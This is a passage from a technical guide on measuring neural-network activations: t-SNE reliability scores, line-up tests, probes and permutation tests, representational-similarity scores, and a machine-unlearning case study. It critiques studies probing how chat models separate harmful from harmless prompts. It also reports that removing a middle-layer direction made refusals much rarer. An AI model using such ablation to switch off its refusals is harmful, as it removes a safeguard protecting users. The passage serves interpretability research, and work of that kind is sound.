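On the map of CIFAR-10 images and textures, the perturbation score distinguished misplaced textures from genuine members of three clusters with an average AUROC of 0.75, so it still made many mistakes. Kernel PCA, a standard outlier detector, scored 0.70. The perturbation scores also correlated with the classifier's uncertainty about each image (0.49 to 0.64).

EMBEDR and scDEED test whether the map preserves each point's neighbourhood better than chance would, and DynamicViz resamples the data to see how stable each dot is. Liu, Ma and Zhong compared these methods with the perturbation scores on a rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points that t-SNE had torn in two. The perturbation scores were high exactly along the tear, DynamicViz flagged the tear and both ends of the sheet, and EMBEDR and scDEED flagged most of the map.

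Computing the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop for a set of 5,000 images. An approximation and a quick screening step reduced this to about half a second per point. Computing singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

Both scores assume that changing one input barely moves the other dots. Liu, Ma and Zhong tested this by deleting single points from samples of 1,000 to 5,000 points, drawn from four datasets. The map moved by only 3% to 7% of its size. The added point that destroyed two clusters had a larger effect because it was deliberately placed where it would do the most damage. The scores should work for typical activations, but they could fail if one input is a near neighbour of almost all the others.

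### A blind line-up

Scores for individual dots cannot show whether two networks' maps differ more than they would by chance. One way to test this is a blind line-up, in which readers try to pick out the map that differs from the rest.

Suppose a company has 19 copies of its chatbot that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, along with one compressed model. A researcher maps the same prompts for all 20 networks, using the same settings, colours and rule for choosing a run. The researcher then shows the maps, in random order and without model names, to a reader who has never seen them, and asks which one looks most different. If compression has changed nothing visible in the maps, the reader has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the compressed model.

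Asking more readers shows how reliably people see the difference, but it does not lower the 5% chance of a false alarm. The compressed model's map might be the oddest of the 20 by chance, and then every reader would choose it. Only adding more control networks can reduce this risk. With five controls, the chance of a false alarm is one in six, which is too high for the result to be strong evidence.

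Without control networks, the researcher can use 19 t-SNE runs of the original model instead. This shows only whether the difference between the two networks is larger than the variation between t-SNE runs, and a harmless change of training seed might stand out just as clearly.

Separate maps have no common axes, so readers should ignore rotations, reflections and the order of the clusters, or the researcher should align all the maps in the same way.

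A line-up can also test a single map. To check whether its clusters could be noise, the researcher hides it among 19 maps of random data with the same number of points and the same overall variances and correlations. At perplexity 2, all 20 maps may be full of clumps, so the real one will stand out only if its structure is stronger than the noise. To check whether the colours form a real pattern, the researcher hides the map among 19 copies with shuffled labels.

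If readers fail to find the compressed model, the researcher can run a second line-up with new readers, replacing the compressed model with a copy fine-tuned to comply with 5% of the harmful requests. If the new readers miss that copy too, the first group's failure is little evidence that compression left the model unchanged.

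## Measuring whether the conditions separate in the original activations

A t-SNE map cannot show how strongly two conditions separate, and it can show gaps that are not in the data. It is safer to measure separation on the full activation vectors at every layer and print the results beside the maps. Useful measurements are probe accuracy, the share of each input's nearest neighbours with the same label, the silhouette score, and a permutation test on the distance between the groups. Their results can differ because they are sensitive to different kinds of separation.

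### Training and scoring a probe

Most probes classify activations by logistic regression, which estimates

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $y$ is 1 for one condition and 0 for the other. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The prediction depends only on where $x$ lies along the direction $w$, so a high score means that a flat boundary can divide the conditions.

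The score has to come from inputs that were not used to train the probe. With 350 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one.

A random split between training and test prompts may not be strict enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos merged the prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart. He trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the probe could not succeed by memorising how one type of prompt is worded.

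A probe also needs baselines. The weakest baseline always guesses the larger group. Two that are harder to beat are a probe on an untrained network and a classifier that sees only the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

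### Neighbours and silhouettes

Nearest-neighbour label agreement requires no training. For each input, find the $k$ closest activation vectors, $N_k(i)$, and count how many have the same label:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

With 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, chance agreement is $299/599$, or just under 50%. With 15 triggered prompts among 600, it is 95%, because almost all the prompts and their neighbours are untriggered. The score should therefore be reported separately for each condition. For the triggered prompts, chance is $14/599$, or 2.3%.

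Matched prompts can push the score below chance. If every prompt's nearest neighbour is its own partner from the other condition, $A_1$ is zero, even if a probe separates the conditions perfectly. Excluding each prompt's partner from its neighbours avoids this.

The silhouette score uses distances instead of ranks. For input $i$, let $a_i$ be the mean distance to the other inputs in its group and $b_i$ the mean distance to the nearest other group. Then

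$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score for the layer is the average of the $s_i$. Groups that overlap completely score about 0.

Clusters can be separate even when their silhouette score is low. The earlier example had two Gaussian clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 30 apart. Their silhouette score is only 0.02, but they do not overlap along the line between their centres. With 300 points per cluster, neighbour agreement would also be close to 100%.

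### Testing the distance between groups

The distance between the two groups' average activations is easy to compute:

$$T = \|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0\|$$

The distance between the two groups' averages means little by itself, because it is positive even when the groups do not differ. If each of 4,096 dimensions contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two groups of 300 will be about 5.2 apart by chance.

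A permutation test measures this chance distance directly. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the distance, and repeats this $B$ times. If $T_b$ is the distance after shuffle $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. For matched pairs, the shuffles should swap labels only within pairs.

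The test is sensitive to any difference in the averages. With enough prompts, a trivial difference in punctuation can give a tiny p-value, so the result is best reported with a measure of how large the difference is, such as probe accuracy.

Testing many layers raises the risk of a false alarm. If 32 layers gave independent results and none had a real difference, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/32 = 0.0016$. A p-value that small requires at least 639 shuffles. Testing two networks doubles the number of tests, but naming three layers in advance, as in the claim about the compressed chatbot, reduces it to three per network.

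Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results, as they usually do. An alternative is to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and standardise the distance at layer $l$:

$$z_l = \frac{T_l - \text{mean of the shuffled } T_l}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled } T_l}$$

The researcher records the largest $z$ from each shuffle. A layer's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest $z$ is at least as high as that layer's $z$ under the real labelling, which again counts as one of the shuffles. Distances often grow with depth, so without standardising, the last layers would dominate the maximum.

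Choosing the best layer for a probe creates the same problem. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, depending on which group was left out.

None of these tests shows whether two networks separate the conditions equally well. Two networks with almost the same score can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The difference between their scores has to be compared with the differences within a reference population.

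### Scores computed on the map

Some studies calculate these scores from the positions of the dots instead of the activations. Chavlis and Poirazi computed the silhouette score and the agreement among 11 neighbours on the t-SNE maps of their ordinary and branched image classifiers. Rauber and colleagues also used maps to calculate neighbourhood hit scores for handwritten digits.

Chavlis and Poirazi did check how far the maps could be trusted. They used a score called trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours:

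$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_{j \in U_i} (r_{ij} - k), \qquad Z = \frac{nk(2n - 3k - 1)}{2}$$

Here $U_i$ contains the dots that are among the $k$ nearest to dot $i$ on the map but not in the original space, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of input $j$ among the neighbours of input $i$ in the original space. A dot from far away in the original space adds a larger penalty than one that just missed the top $k$. Dividing by $Z$, the largest possible total penalty, keeps the score between 0 and 1. They found high scores and concluded that the measurements on the maps reflect the original activations.

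That conclusion is reasonable for neighbour agreement but not for the silhouette score, because trustworthiness ignores the size of the distances. An impostor dataset has a much lower silhouette score than the original, but the two can have the same map, and their trustworthiness is then the same.

Trustworthiness was also higher for the branched networks than for the ordinary ones, so distortion may explain part of the difference between their map scores. Chavlis and Poirazi repeated the training and the t-SNE runs and applied a Bonferroni correction, but this shows only that the maps differ reliably. They could have tested whether the networks themselves differ by applying the same formulas to the original activations.

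In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ran UMAP twice, with the same settings, on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain. One map split a class in two and the other kept it together. The second map had a higher silhouette score, but the scores could not show whether the split was real. All members of the class were connected in the neighbour graph that UMAP builds before placing any dots, so the split came from the placement.

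They propose scoring this graph directly. For t-SNE, their precision score is the share of a point's neighbour probability that goes to points with its label:

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} p_{ij}}{\sum_j p_{ij}}$$

The precision calculation leaves out the weakest links, which hold 10% of the total probability. In a test with three clusters of 50 points, precision was 1 at perplexity 68, 0.92 at 80 and 0.37 at 149. The last value is close to the 0.33 expected by chance, so no plot based on the probabilities at perplexity 149 could be expected to show the clusters.

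Precision was also 1 at perplexity 2, where the map broke each cluster into fragments. Van der Hoorn and colleagues therefore add a recall score that measures how well points with the same label connect. These scores help with choosing a perplexity, but they do not replace a silhouette score or a probe on the activations, because the $p_{ij}$ no longer contain the added constant.

### Malicious questions in base and chat models

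Maps and probes gave conflicting impressions in a study of base and chat models. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in five model families, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

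The malicious questions came from three safety benchmarks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each wrote 250 normal questions. The researchers drew a random sample of 500 and held out 30% for testing. At every layer, they trained two probes on the last token's activations: a linear support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

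Accuracy was close to chance on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more layers. Base models scored about as well as chat models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues concluded that language models learn ethical concepts during their original training, before anyone trains them to refuse.

By contrast, the t-SNE maps, drawn at perplexity 30 with 3,000 steps, showed a clear boundary between malicious and normal questions only after eight or nine layers in most chat models. In base models, the maps did not separate the questions well at any depth. Someone who saw only the maps might have concluded that the two kinds of question do not separate in base models' activations.

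Zhou, Yu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to t-SNE being less sensitive than the probes. This is plausible because a probe uses the labels to find one direction that helps separate the classes, while t-SNE uses distances, which depend on every direction. The difference between malicious and normal questions may account for a small part of the variation in a base model's activations and a much larger part in those of a chat model that is about to refuse. The prompt format could also contribute, since base models have no official chat template.

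#### What the label controls show

The larger problem is that the malicious questions all came from a benchmark, while a chatbot wrote all the normal ones. A probe could reach 95% by detecting each source's style, without using any information about ethics.

An appendix contains two controls that used only the 500 normal questions. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions, then gave one label to half of them and another label to the rest. The probes mostly scored around 50% on held-out questions, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes could not overfit. But a probe that memorises random labels also scores around 50% on new questions, because random labels have no pattern that carries over. The low score on the embeddings is no better as evidence, because the last token in the chat format is part of the template and has the same embedding for every question.

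For Mistral and Llama 3 in the chat format, the shuffled labels gave average accuracies of 66% to 67%. A mistake in the group sizes is a more likely cause than the one the researchers suspected, a feature of these models' attention mechanism. Some of the reported accuracies, such as 0.698 and 0.729, are possible with 225 test questions but not with 150. A test set of 225 would be 30% of 750 questions, and if 250 of those had one label and 500 the other, always guessing the more common label would score 67%.

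The other control labelled the normal questions by whether GPT-4 or Claude wrote them. The probes classified them with an average accuracy of 94% to 97% across layers, although the two models' questions covered very similar topics. GPT-4's questions averaged 9.8 tokens and Claude's 13.9, but the researchers could not establish whether length was the reason for the high accuracy.

This result badly weakens the conclusion about ethical concepts. If the probes can separate harmless questions from two chatbots this well, they can probably also separate questions from a chatbot and a benchmark, whatever the topic. The study shows that base and chat models both represent the two collections differently from an early layer, but not that the difference is about harm.

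*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same design, with 500 harmful prompts from safety datasets and 500 harmless ones from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Probes scored nearly 100% at every layer of the chat models tested, and t-SNE maps of one attention head separated the groups at every layer. Both methods would pick up a difference in source, so their agreement doesn't show that the groups were separated by harmfulness.

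### What better-controlled prompts changed

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such probes relied on the phrasing of instructions and on trigger words, and that they distinguished malicious from harmless text poorly once these patterns were controlled for.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared two kinds of harmless prompts, ordinary instructions from an unrelated set and XSTest prompts that resemble harmful requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 with the unrelated prompts but 0.534 with the XSTest prompts. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to translations. The table gives the AUROC for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

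| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation may explain part of the drop in Amharic, but it is unlikely to explain all of the losses. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, yet the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by 0.019 in Vietnamese.

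The choice of harmless prompts also changed which layer scored best. With unrelated prompts, the best English score came at layer 13 of 28 in Qwen and layer 3 of 32 in Aya Expanse, a multilingual chat model. With look-alike prompts, it came at layer 23 in Qwen and layer 20 in Aya Expanse. A very accurate probe in the first few layers, like those in the 2024 study, may therefore indicate that the groups differ in surface features.

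The English score of 0.997 is probably somewhat too high, because Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, which can put prompts of the same type in both the training and test sets. They also cite Schwarz (2026), in which a probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.590 and 0.690 when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form.

Later work gives more support to the claim about base models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the chat model derived from each, and to a reasoning model derived from each by fine-tuning on text from a stronger model. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between -0.011 and +0.027. Base models therefore already contain information that helps distinguish safe from unsafe requests with similar wording, and the same probe can still use it after further training.

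This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, a probe pointing in the old direction would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, which is 82% at 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

### Plotting one direction over depth

A curve can summarise separation across layers more compactly than a row of maps. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, find a direction $v_l$ at each layer $l$ that separates harmful from safe prompts, then plot the cosine between it and each prompt's activations $h_l$:

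$$c_l(x) = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|h_l\| \, \|v_l\|}$$

To find the direction, they use linear discriminant analysis:

$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\big(\mu_l^{\text{harm}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The difference between the averages, $\mu_l^{\text{harm}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}$, points from the safe prompts to the harmful ones. Multiplying by the inverse of $S_l$, the scatter within the groups, reduces the weight of directions in which prompts with the same label vary a lot. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, $S_l$ has no inverse, so it is blended with a multiple of the identity matrix.

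In their models, the curves for harmful prompts stayed near zero in the early layers and then rose through the middle and late ones. The curves for benign prompts stayed close to zero on average. Curves like these are suited to comparing two networks because they share the same axes, depth and projection. If the networks have different numbers of layers, depth can be plotted as a percentage.

The direction is fitted separately at each layer, so a rising curve shows that the best available direction separates the groups of prompts more widely, not that a prompt is moving along one fixed axis. The plotted prompts must also be different from those used to find the directions, because with thousands of dimensions, a fitted direction can show a wide gap between the prompts it was fitted to even if their labels were shuffled. Dividing the gap between the groups by the spread within them makes layers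 and networks easier to compare.

The directions from five random splits of the data were very similar, with cosines above 0.97 between them. But each split used 80% of the same collection for training, so any two shared most of their prompts, and the directions could still be specific to that dataset. Noël's directions, by contrast, changed greatly with the framing of the prompts.

When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the learned directions with random ones, their classifier did worse, but its score was still closer to the original than to chance. A plot should therefore include control curves for a few random directions and for directions fitted to shuffled labels.

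A single direction rarely contains all the information that separates the conditions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes removing a probe's direction from the activations and training new probes on what remained, and the new probes were also highly accurate. So if a curve is flat in one network and rises in another, the first network may still separate the conditions along other directions.

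### Information that the network does not use

A probe can separate the conditions using information that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose a layer has two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the condition determines $x_2$, but the next layer gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. A probe on this layer scores 100%, yet changing $x_2$ doesn't change the network's output.

Control tasks address a related worry, that a probe's accuracy reflects its own ability to learn rather than a separation already present in the activations. The researcher invents labels that are unrelated to the condition but follow a rule the probe could learn. For example, a coin toss could assign a label to each opening verb, so that every prompt beginning with "build" might get label 1 and every prompt beginning with "find" label 0. The probe then trains on some prompts and is tested on others with the same verbs.

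If the probe scores 97% on the real condition and 95% on the invented one, the high score is little evidence that the activations represent harm, because the probe can learn almost any grouping of these prompts. If it scores 97% and 55%, the real condition is much easier to find in the activations than the invented one. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts does not test whether the probe can learn almost any grouping, because no probe can predict a new prompt's random label better than chance.

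Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. One method removes a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and lets the network continue from $h'$. Mohammad and Bayazıt did this with harmful prompts that two chat models normally refused. Removing the direction at the layer where the curve rose most steeply made refusals much less common, while removing it at an early or late layer had a much smaller effect. That is good evidence that the middle-layer direction influences refusal. Removing random directions at the same layer would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing that layer at all.

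Hu and colleagues intervened on attention heads instead. They trained a probe on each head to tell correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. In the first 11 layers, they switched off the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on the questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but the share of its responses judged safe fell only from 100% to 99.6%.

They conclude that refusing harmful requests does not depend on reasoning. But the reasoning probes in those layers scored close to 50%, so the probes' ranking of the heads may have been largely noise. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether selecting heads by probe score made a difference.

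The experiment is more informative about the probes for harm, which scored nearly 100% throughout the same layers. The heads that Hu and colleagues switched off therefore almost certainly contained information that distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but the model still gave safe responses without them. The model may normally use these heads, but it did not need them, perhaps because other heads supplied the same information.

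## Measuring whether two networks have similar activations

Probe accuracy and silhouette scores describe one network at a time, and two networks can match on both while arranging the inputs differently. Since separately trained networks have no common coordinates, most scores for comparing them use relations between inputs, such as whether two prompts that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

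### Five scores on one example

Suppose we have four prompts, one harmful and one harmless on each of two topics. Network A has one activation that varies with the topic and another that varies less strongly with whether the prompt is harmful. Network B has only the topic activation.

| Prompt | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Harmless, chemistry | (2, -1) | 2 |
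| Harmful, cooking | (-2, 1) | -2 |
| Harmless, cooking | (-2, -1) | -2 |

A probe could identify the harmful prompts perfectly in network A but only guess in network B.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between every pair of inputs in the two networks. The six squared distances are 4, 16, 20, 20, 16 and 4 in network A, and 0, 16, 16, 16, 16 and 0 in network B. The RSA score is the correlation between these two lists, which is 0.97.

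Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. Subtract each network's average activation vector, then let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one network and $L_{ij}$ the same in the other:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The averages in the example are already zero. The first row of $K$ is $(5, 3, -3, -5)$ and the first row of $L$ is $(4, 4, -4, -4)$, so their products add up to 64. The other three rows also give 64 each, for a total of 256. The square roots are 16.49 and 16, and CKA is $256/(16.49 \times 16) = 0.97$.

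So both scores are close to their maximum of 1 although network B has no information about harm. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, give a version of the formula that explains why:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of principal component $i$ in the first network and $u_i$ is its pattern across the inputs, while $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are the corresponding quantities for the second network. In network A, topic has a strength of 16 and harm a strength of 4. The formula squares these to 256 and 16, so harm barely affects the result, even though it accounts for a fifth of the variance.

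Activations must be centred before computing CKA. Suppose one network encodes only topic and the other only harm, both as 1 or -1, and each has an extra activation that is always 10. CKA is 0 with centring and 0.9999 without it.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. With both sets centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1,

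$$d^2 = \min_R \|X - YR\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, and zeros fill the missing dimensions of the narrower network. In the example $d^2$ is 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 2. Harm counts for more than it does in CKA, because CKA compares variances and Procrustes distance compares their square roots.

A shared-nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one network and its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. In the example, the overlap is 100% for $k = 1$, since every prompt's nearest neighbour in both networks is the other prompt on its topic. With 600 prompts and $k = 10$, two unrelated networks would have an overlap of about 1.7%.

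Model stitching tests whether one network can use the other's activations. The researcher connects the early layers of network B to the later layers of network A through a small trainable layer, usually a linear one, and measures the combined network's accuracy. If network A uses its harm activation to refuse harmful requests and network B lacks that information, the combined network can do no better than chance at refusing them, because no stitching layer can restore the missing information. In this example, stitching in the other direction works perfectly, so both directions need testing.

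All five scores stay the same if someone rotates a network's activations, reorders its units, shifts every vector by the same amount or rescales them all together. They differ in how they respond to two other changes:

| Score | Same constant added to all squared distances | Some directions stretched more than others |
|---|---|---|
| RSA on squared distances | No effect | Changes the score |
| CKA | Changes the score | Changes the score |
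| Procrustes distance | Changes the score | Changes the score |
| Shared nearest neighbours | No effect | Can change the score |
| Stitching with a linear layer | No effect | No effect |

RSA and shared neighbours therefore have the same weakness as t-SNE. For example, the earlier impostor dataset was made by adding 100 to every squared distance. With 300 points in each of two clusters, RSA between the original and the impostor is exactly 1, while CKA is 0.72.

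### When CKA gives the wrong impression

One unusual input can sharply lower a CKA score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Davari and colleagues, who took two identical sets of activations and moved a single point in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. In the dataset with two clusters of 300, moving one point far enough away lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.002. Davari and colleagues also adjusted several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while hardly changing what the network did.

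Redundant units have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push CKA to zero. If network A had 100 copies of its harm unit, the next layer could compute exactly the same thing with the corresponding weights divided by 100, but CKA between the versions with and without the copies would be 0.28.

CKA can also be far too high when there are many more dimensions than inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that it then approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activations. For independent Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $p$ dimensions, the score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.87 with 600 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. A debiased version of CKA, which ranges from -1 to 1, corrects for this and is the better choice for comparing language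 models on a few hundred prompts.

No score has been best for everything in benchmarks. Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, collected networks that behaved differently and checked whether larger differences in behaviour correlated with larger differences in each score. Procrustes distance did well on most of their tasks, but no score tracked accuracy on a stress test involving numbers. In later comparisons covered by the survey, CKA correlated less closely with behaviour than a measure based on topology did, and no measure was consistently best.

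Debiased CKA and Procrustes distance are therefore worth reporting together, both with and without the most extreme inputs. If local structure matters, measuring shared neighbours is also useful. CKA with a Gaussian kernel is another local measure if the kernel is narrow enough. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used a width of 0.2 because results at 0.4 still correlated strongly with those of ordinary CKA.

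Even a carefully computed score is hard to interpret alone. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the accuracy of a stitched network. Judging whether a score of 0.8 is high requires a reference population to show how similar two networks are when they differ only by chance.

### A network edited to forget airplanes

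Machine unlearning is an unusually good test of these methods. It edits a trained network to remove the influence of some of its training data, for example after a privacy request. Ideally, the edited network could have come from retraining without those data, so researchers can train networks that way and compare them with the edited one.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used seven unlearning methods to make it forget airplanes. They also trained ten networks on the other nine classes, with different random seeds, as the reference population. They kept one more retrained network out of this population to check that the procedure would not raise a false alarm. All the activations came from the penultimate layer, which feeds directly into the final classifier.

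One of the seven methods, SCRUB, trains the network to match the original's outputs on everything except airplanes, where it trains the outputs to differ. The table shows SCRUB's test results. Similarity scores are averages over the ten reference networks, and the last column shows the range among those networks.

| Measurement | Original | SCRUB | Held-out retrained | Reference interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
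| Accuracy on airplanes | 98.65% | 0.00% | 0.00% | |
| Accuracy on other classes | 98.35% | 98.98% | 98.74% | |
| Membership inference | 81.1% | 40.2% | 26.3% | |
| Probe accuracy on airplanes | 98.2% | 46.0% | 45.1% | |
| CKA, airplanes only | 0.580 | 0.517 | 0.800 | 0.777 to 0.836 |
| CKA, other classes | 0.916 | 0.819 | 0.926 | 0.914 to 0.936 |
| Direction of change, airplanes | | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.934 to 0.960 |
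| Direction of change, other classes | | -0.280 | 0.543 | 0.439 to 0.654 |

SCRUB looks excellent on accuracy. Membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data, works better on the SCRUB network than on the retrained one, a first sign that the two differ. But a probe trained on all ten classes recognises airplanes about equally often in both.

SCRUB also looks best in the t-SNE maps. Its airplanes are scattered while the other classes stay well separated, and Yong and colleagues judge its map the closest to the retrained network's. Four other methods, Amnesiac, SSD, POUR-P and POUR-D, leave the airplanes in a distinct cluster, as in the original network.

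CKA gives almost the opposite ranking. On airplanes, SCRUB scores 0.517, lower than the original network, which had forgotten nothing. The two POUR variants score highest of the seven methods, at 0.627 and 0.630, yet probes trained on their activations recognise airplanes 83.4% and 70.2% of the time.

These results are consistent because the airplane CKA uses only images of airplanes. It compares how the two networks arrange airplanes relative to one another, such as whether jets are far from propeller planes, and doesn't measure how far airplanes are from ships or birds. If an edit shifted every airplane's activations by the same vector, centring would remove the shift and this CKA would not change, even if the airplanes were now in the middle of another class. The probe and the coloured map, however, depend mainly on how airplanes relate to the other classes.

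The low CKA therefore shows that SCRUB's activations differ from those of retrained networks, but not that the difference consists of leftover knowledge about airplanes.

The paper's formula for CKA has no centring step, but the code probably includes one. Another method, UNSIR, scores 0.017 on airplanes, which would be very unlikely without centring because the images are all of one class and the layer's activations cannot be negative.

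#### The decision rule

To decide whether a score is unusual, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten reference networks 10,000 times. For each sample, they built an interval from the scores between pairs of retrained networks and checked whether the tested network fell outside it. The share of samples in which it did so is the outside rate, and it leads to one of three verdicts:

- **Detected**, if the rate is at least 95%.
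- **No signature**, if it is at most 5%.
- **Inconclusive**, for anything in between.

SCRUB's outside rate for CKA was 100% on both airplanes and the other classes, while the held-out retrained network's rates were 0.09% and 0.1%. The test detected all seven methods on all six measures, except that the results for POUR-P were inconclusive on the two measures that used the other classes.

A network whose score falls outside the interval differs detectably from retrained networks, but one whose score falls inside it might still differ in ways that the score misses.

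An outside rate of 100% also leaves some uncertainty, because the 45 pairs formed by the ten networks overlap and so contain much less information than 45 independent comparisons. With ten controls, a new retrained network has a 1 in 11 chance of being the most extreme in a given direction. The held-out network was inconclusive on one measure, with a rate of 18%. SCRUB's airplane CKA is still convincing because it lies 0.26 below the interval, more than four times the interval's width. Its direction score on airplanes lies only 0.009 below the interval, so that verdict of "detected" deserves less confidence.

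#### Which way the activations moved

The direction score is the cosine between two changes in the average activation vector, the change from the original network to the edited one and the change from the original to a retrained one. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point the same way. For images of other classes, SCRUB's cosine was -0.280, so unlearning moved the average partly in the opposite direction from retraining. In a separate comparison with one retrained network, SCRUB also moved the average 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

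Unlike CKA, this test requires the networks to share coordinates. They may do so here because the original and retrained networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related set of images. The high cosines on airplanes are weaker evidence than they look, because both changes are measured from the original network's average. If the original, edited and retrained averages were the same length and at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two changes would still be 0.5.

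Yong and colleagues argue that the remaining differences lie mostly along the direction in which retraining moves the airplanes. They checked this by projecting the activations onto that direction, 100 random directions, and the directions between pairs of retrained networks. The evidence is strong for POUR-P and POUR-D, but for SCRUB the retraining direction did not stand out from the random ones.

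The results also depended on the layer and the score. In the first three of the four layers tested, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, so only the penultimate layer clearly distinguished most of the methods. SVCCA, an older score, reduces both sets of activations to their main directions and then finds the best-correlated combinations. It made the edited networks look more like the retrained one than CKA did. Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it better detects the similarity between independently retrained networks.

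### What relearning adds

Another way to look for leftover knowledge is to measure how quickly a network relearns it. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on just five airplane images and counted how many epochs the networks took to recognise at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
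| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | | |

SCRUB's fast recovery is poor evidence that it had kept any knowledge of airplanes. As the last column shows, a network that labels every image an airplane would get the same result. SSD and POUR-D are more worrying because they relearned airplanes faster than the retrained networks and stayed much more accurate on everything else.

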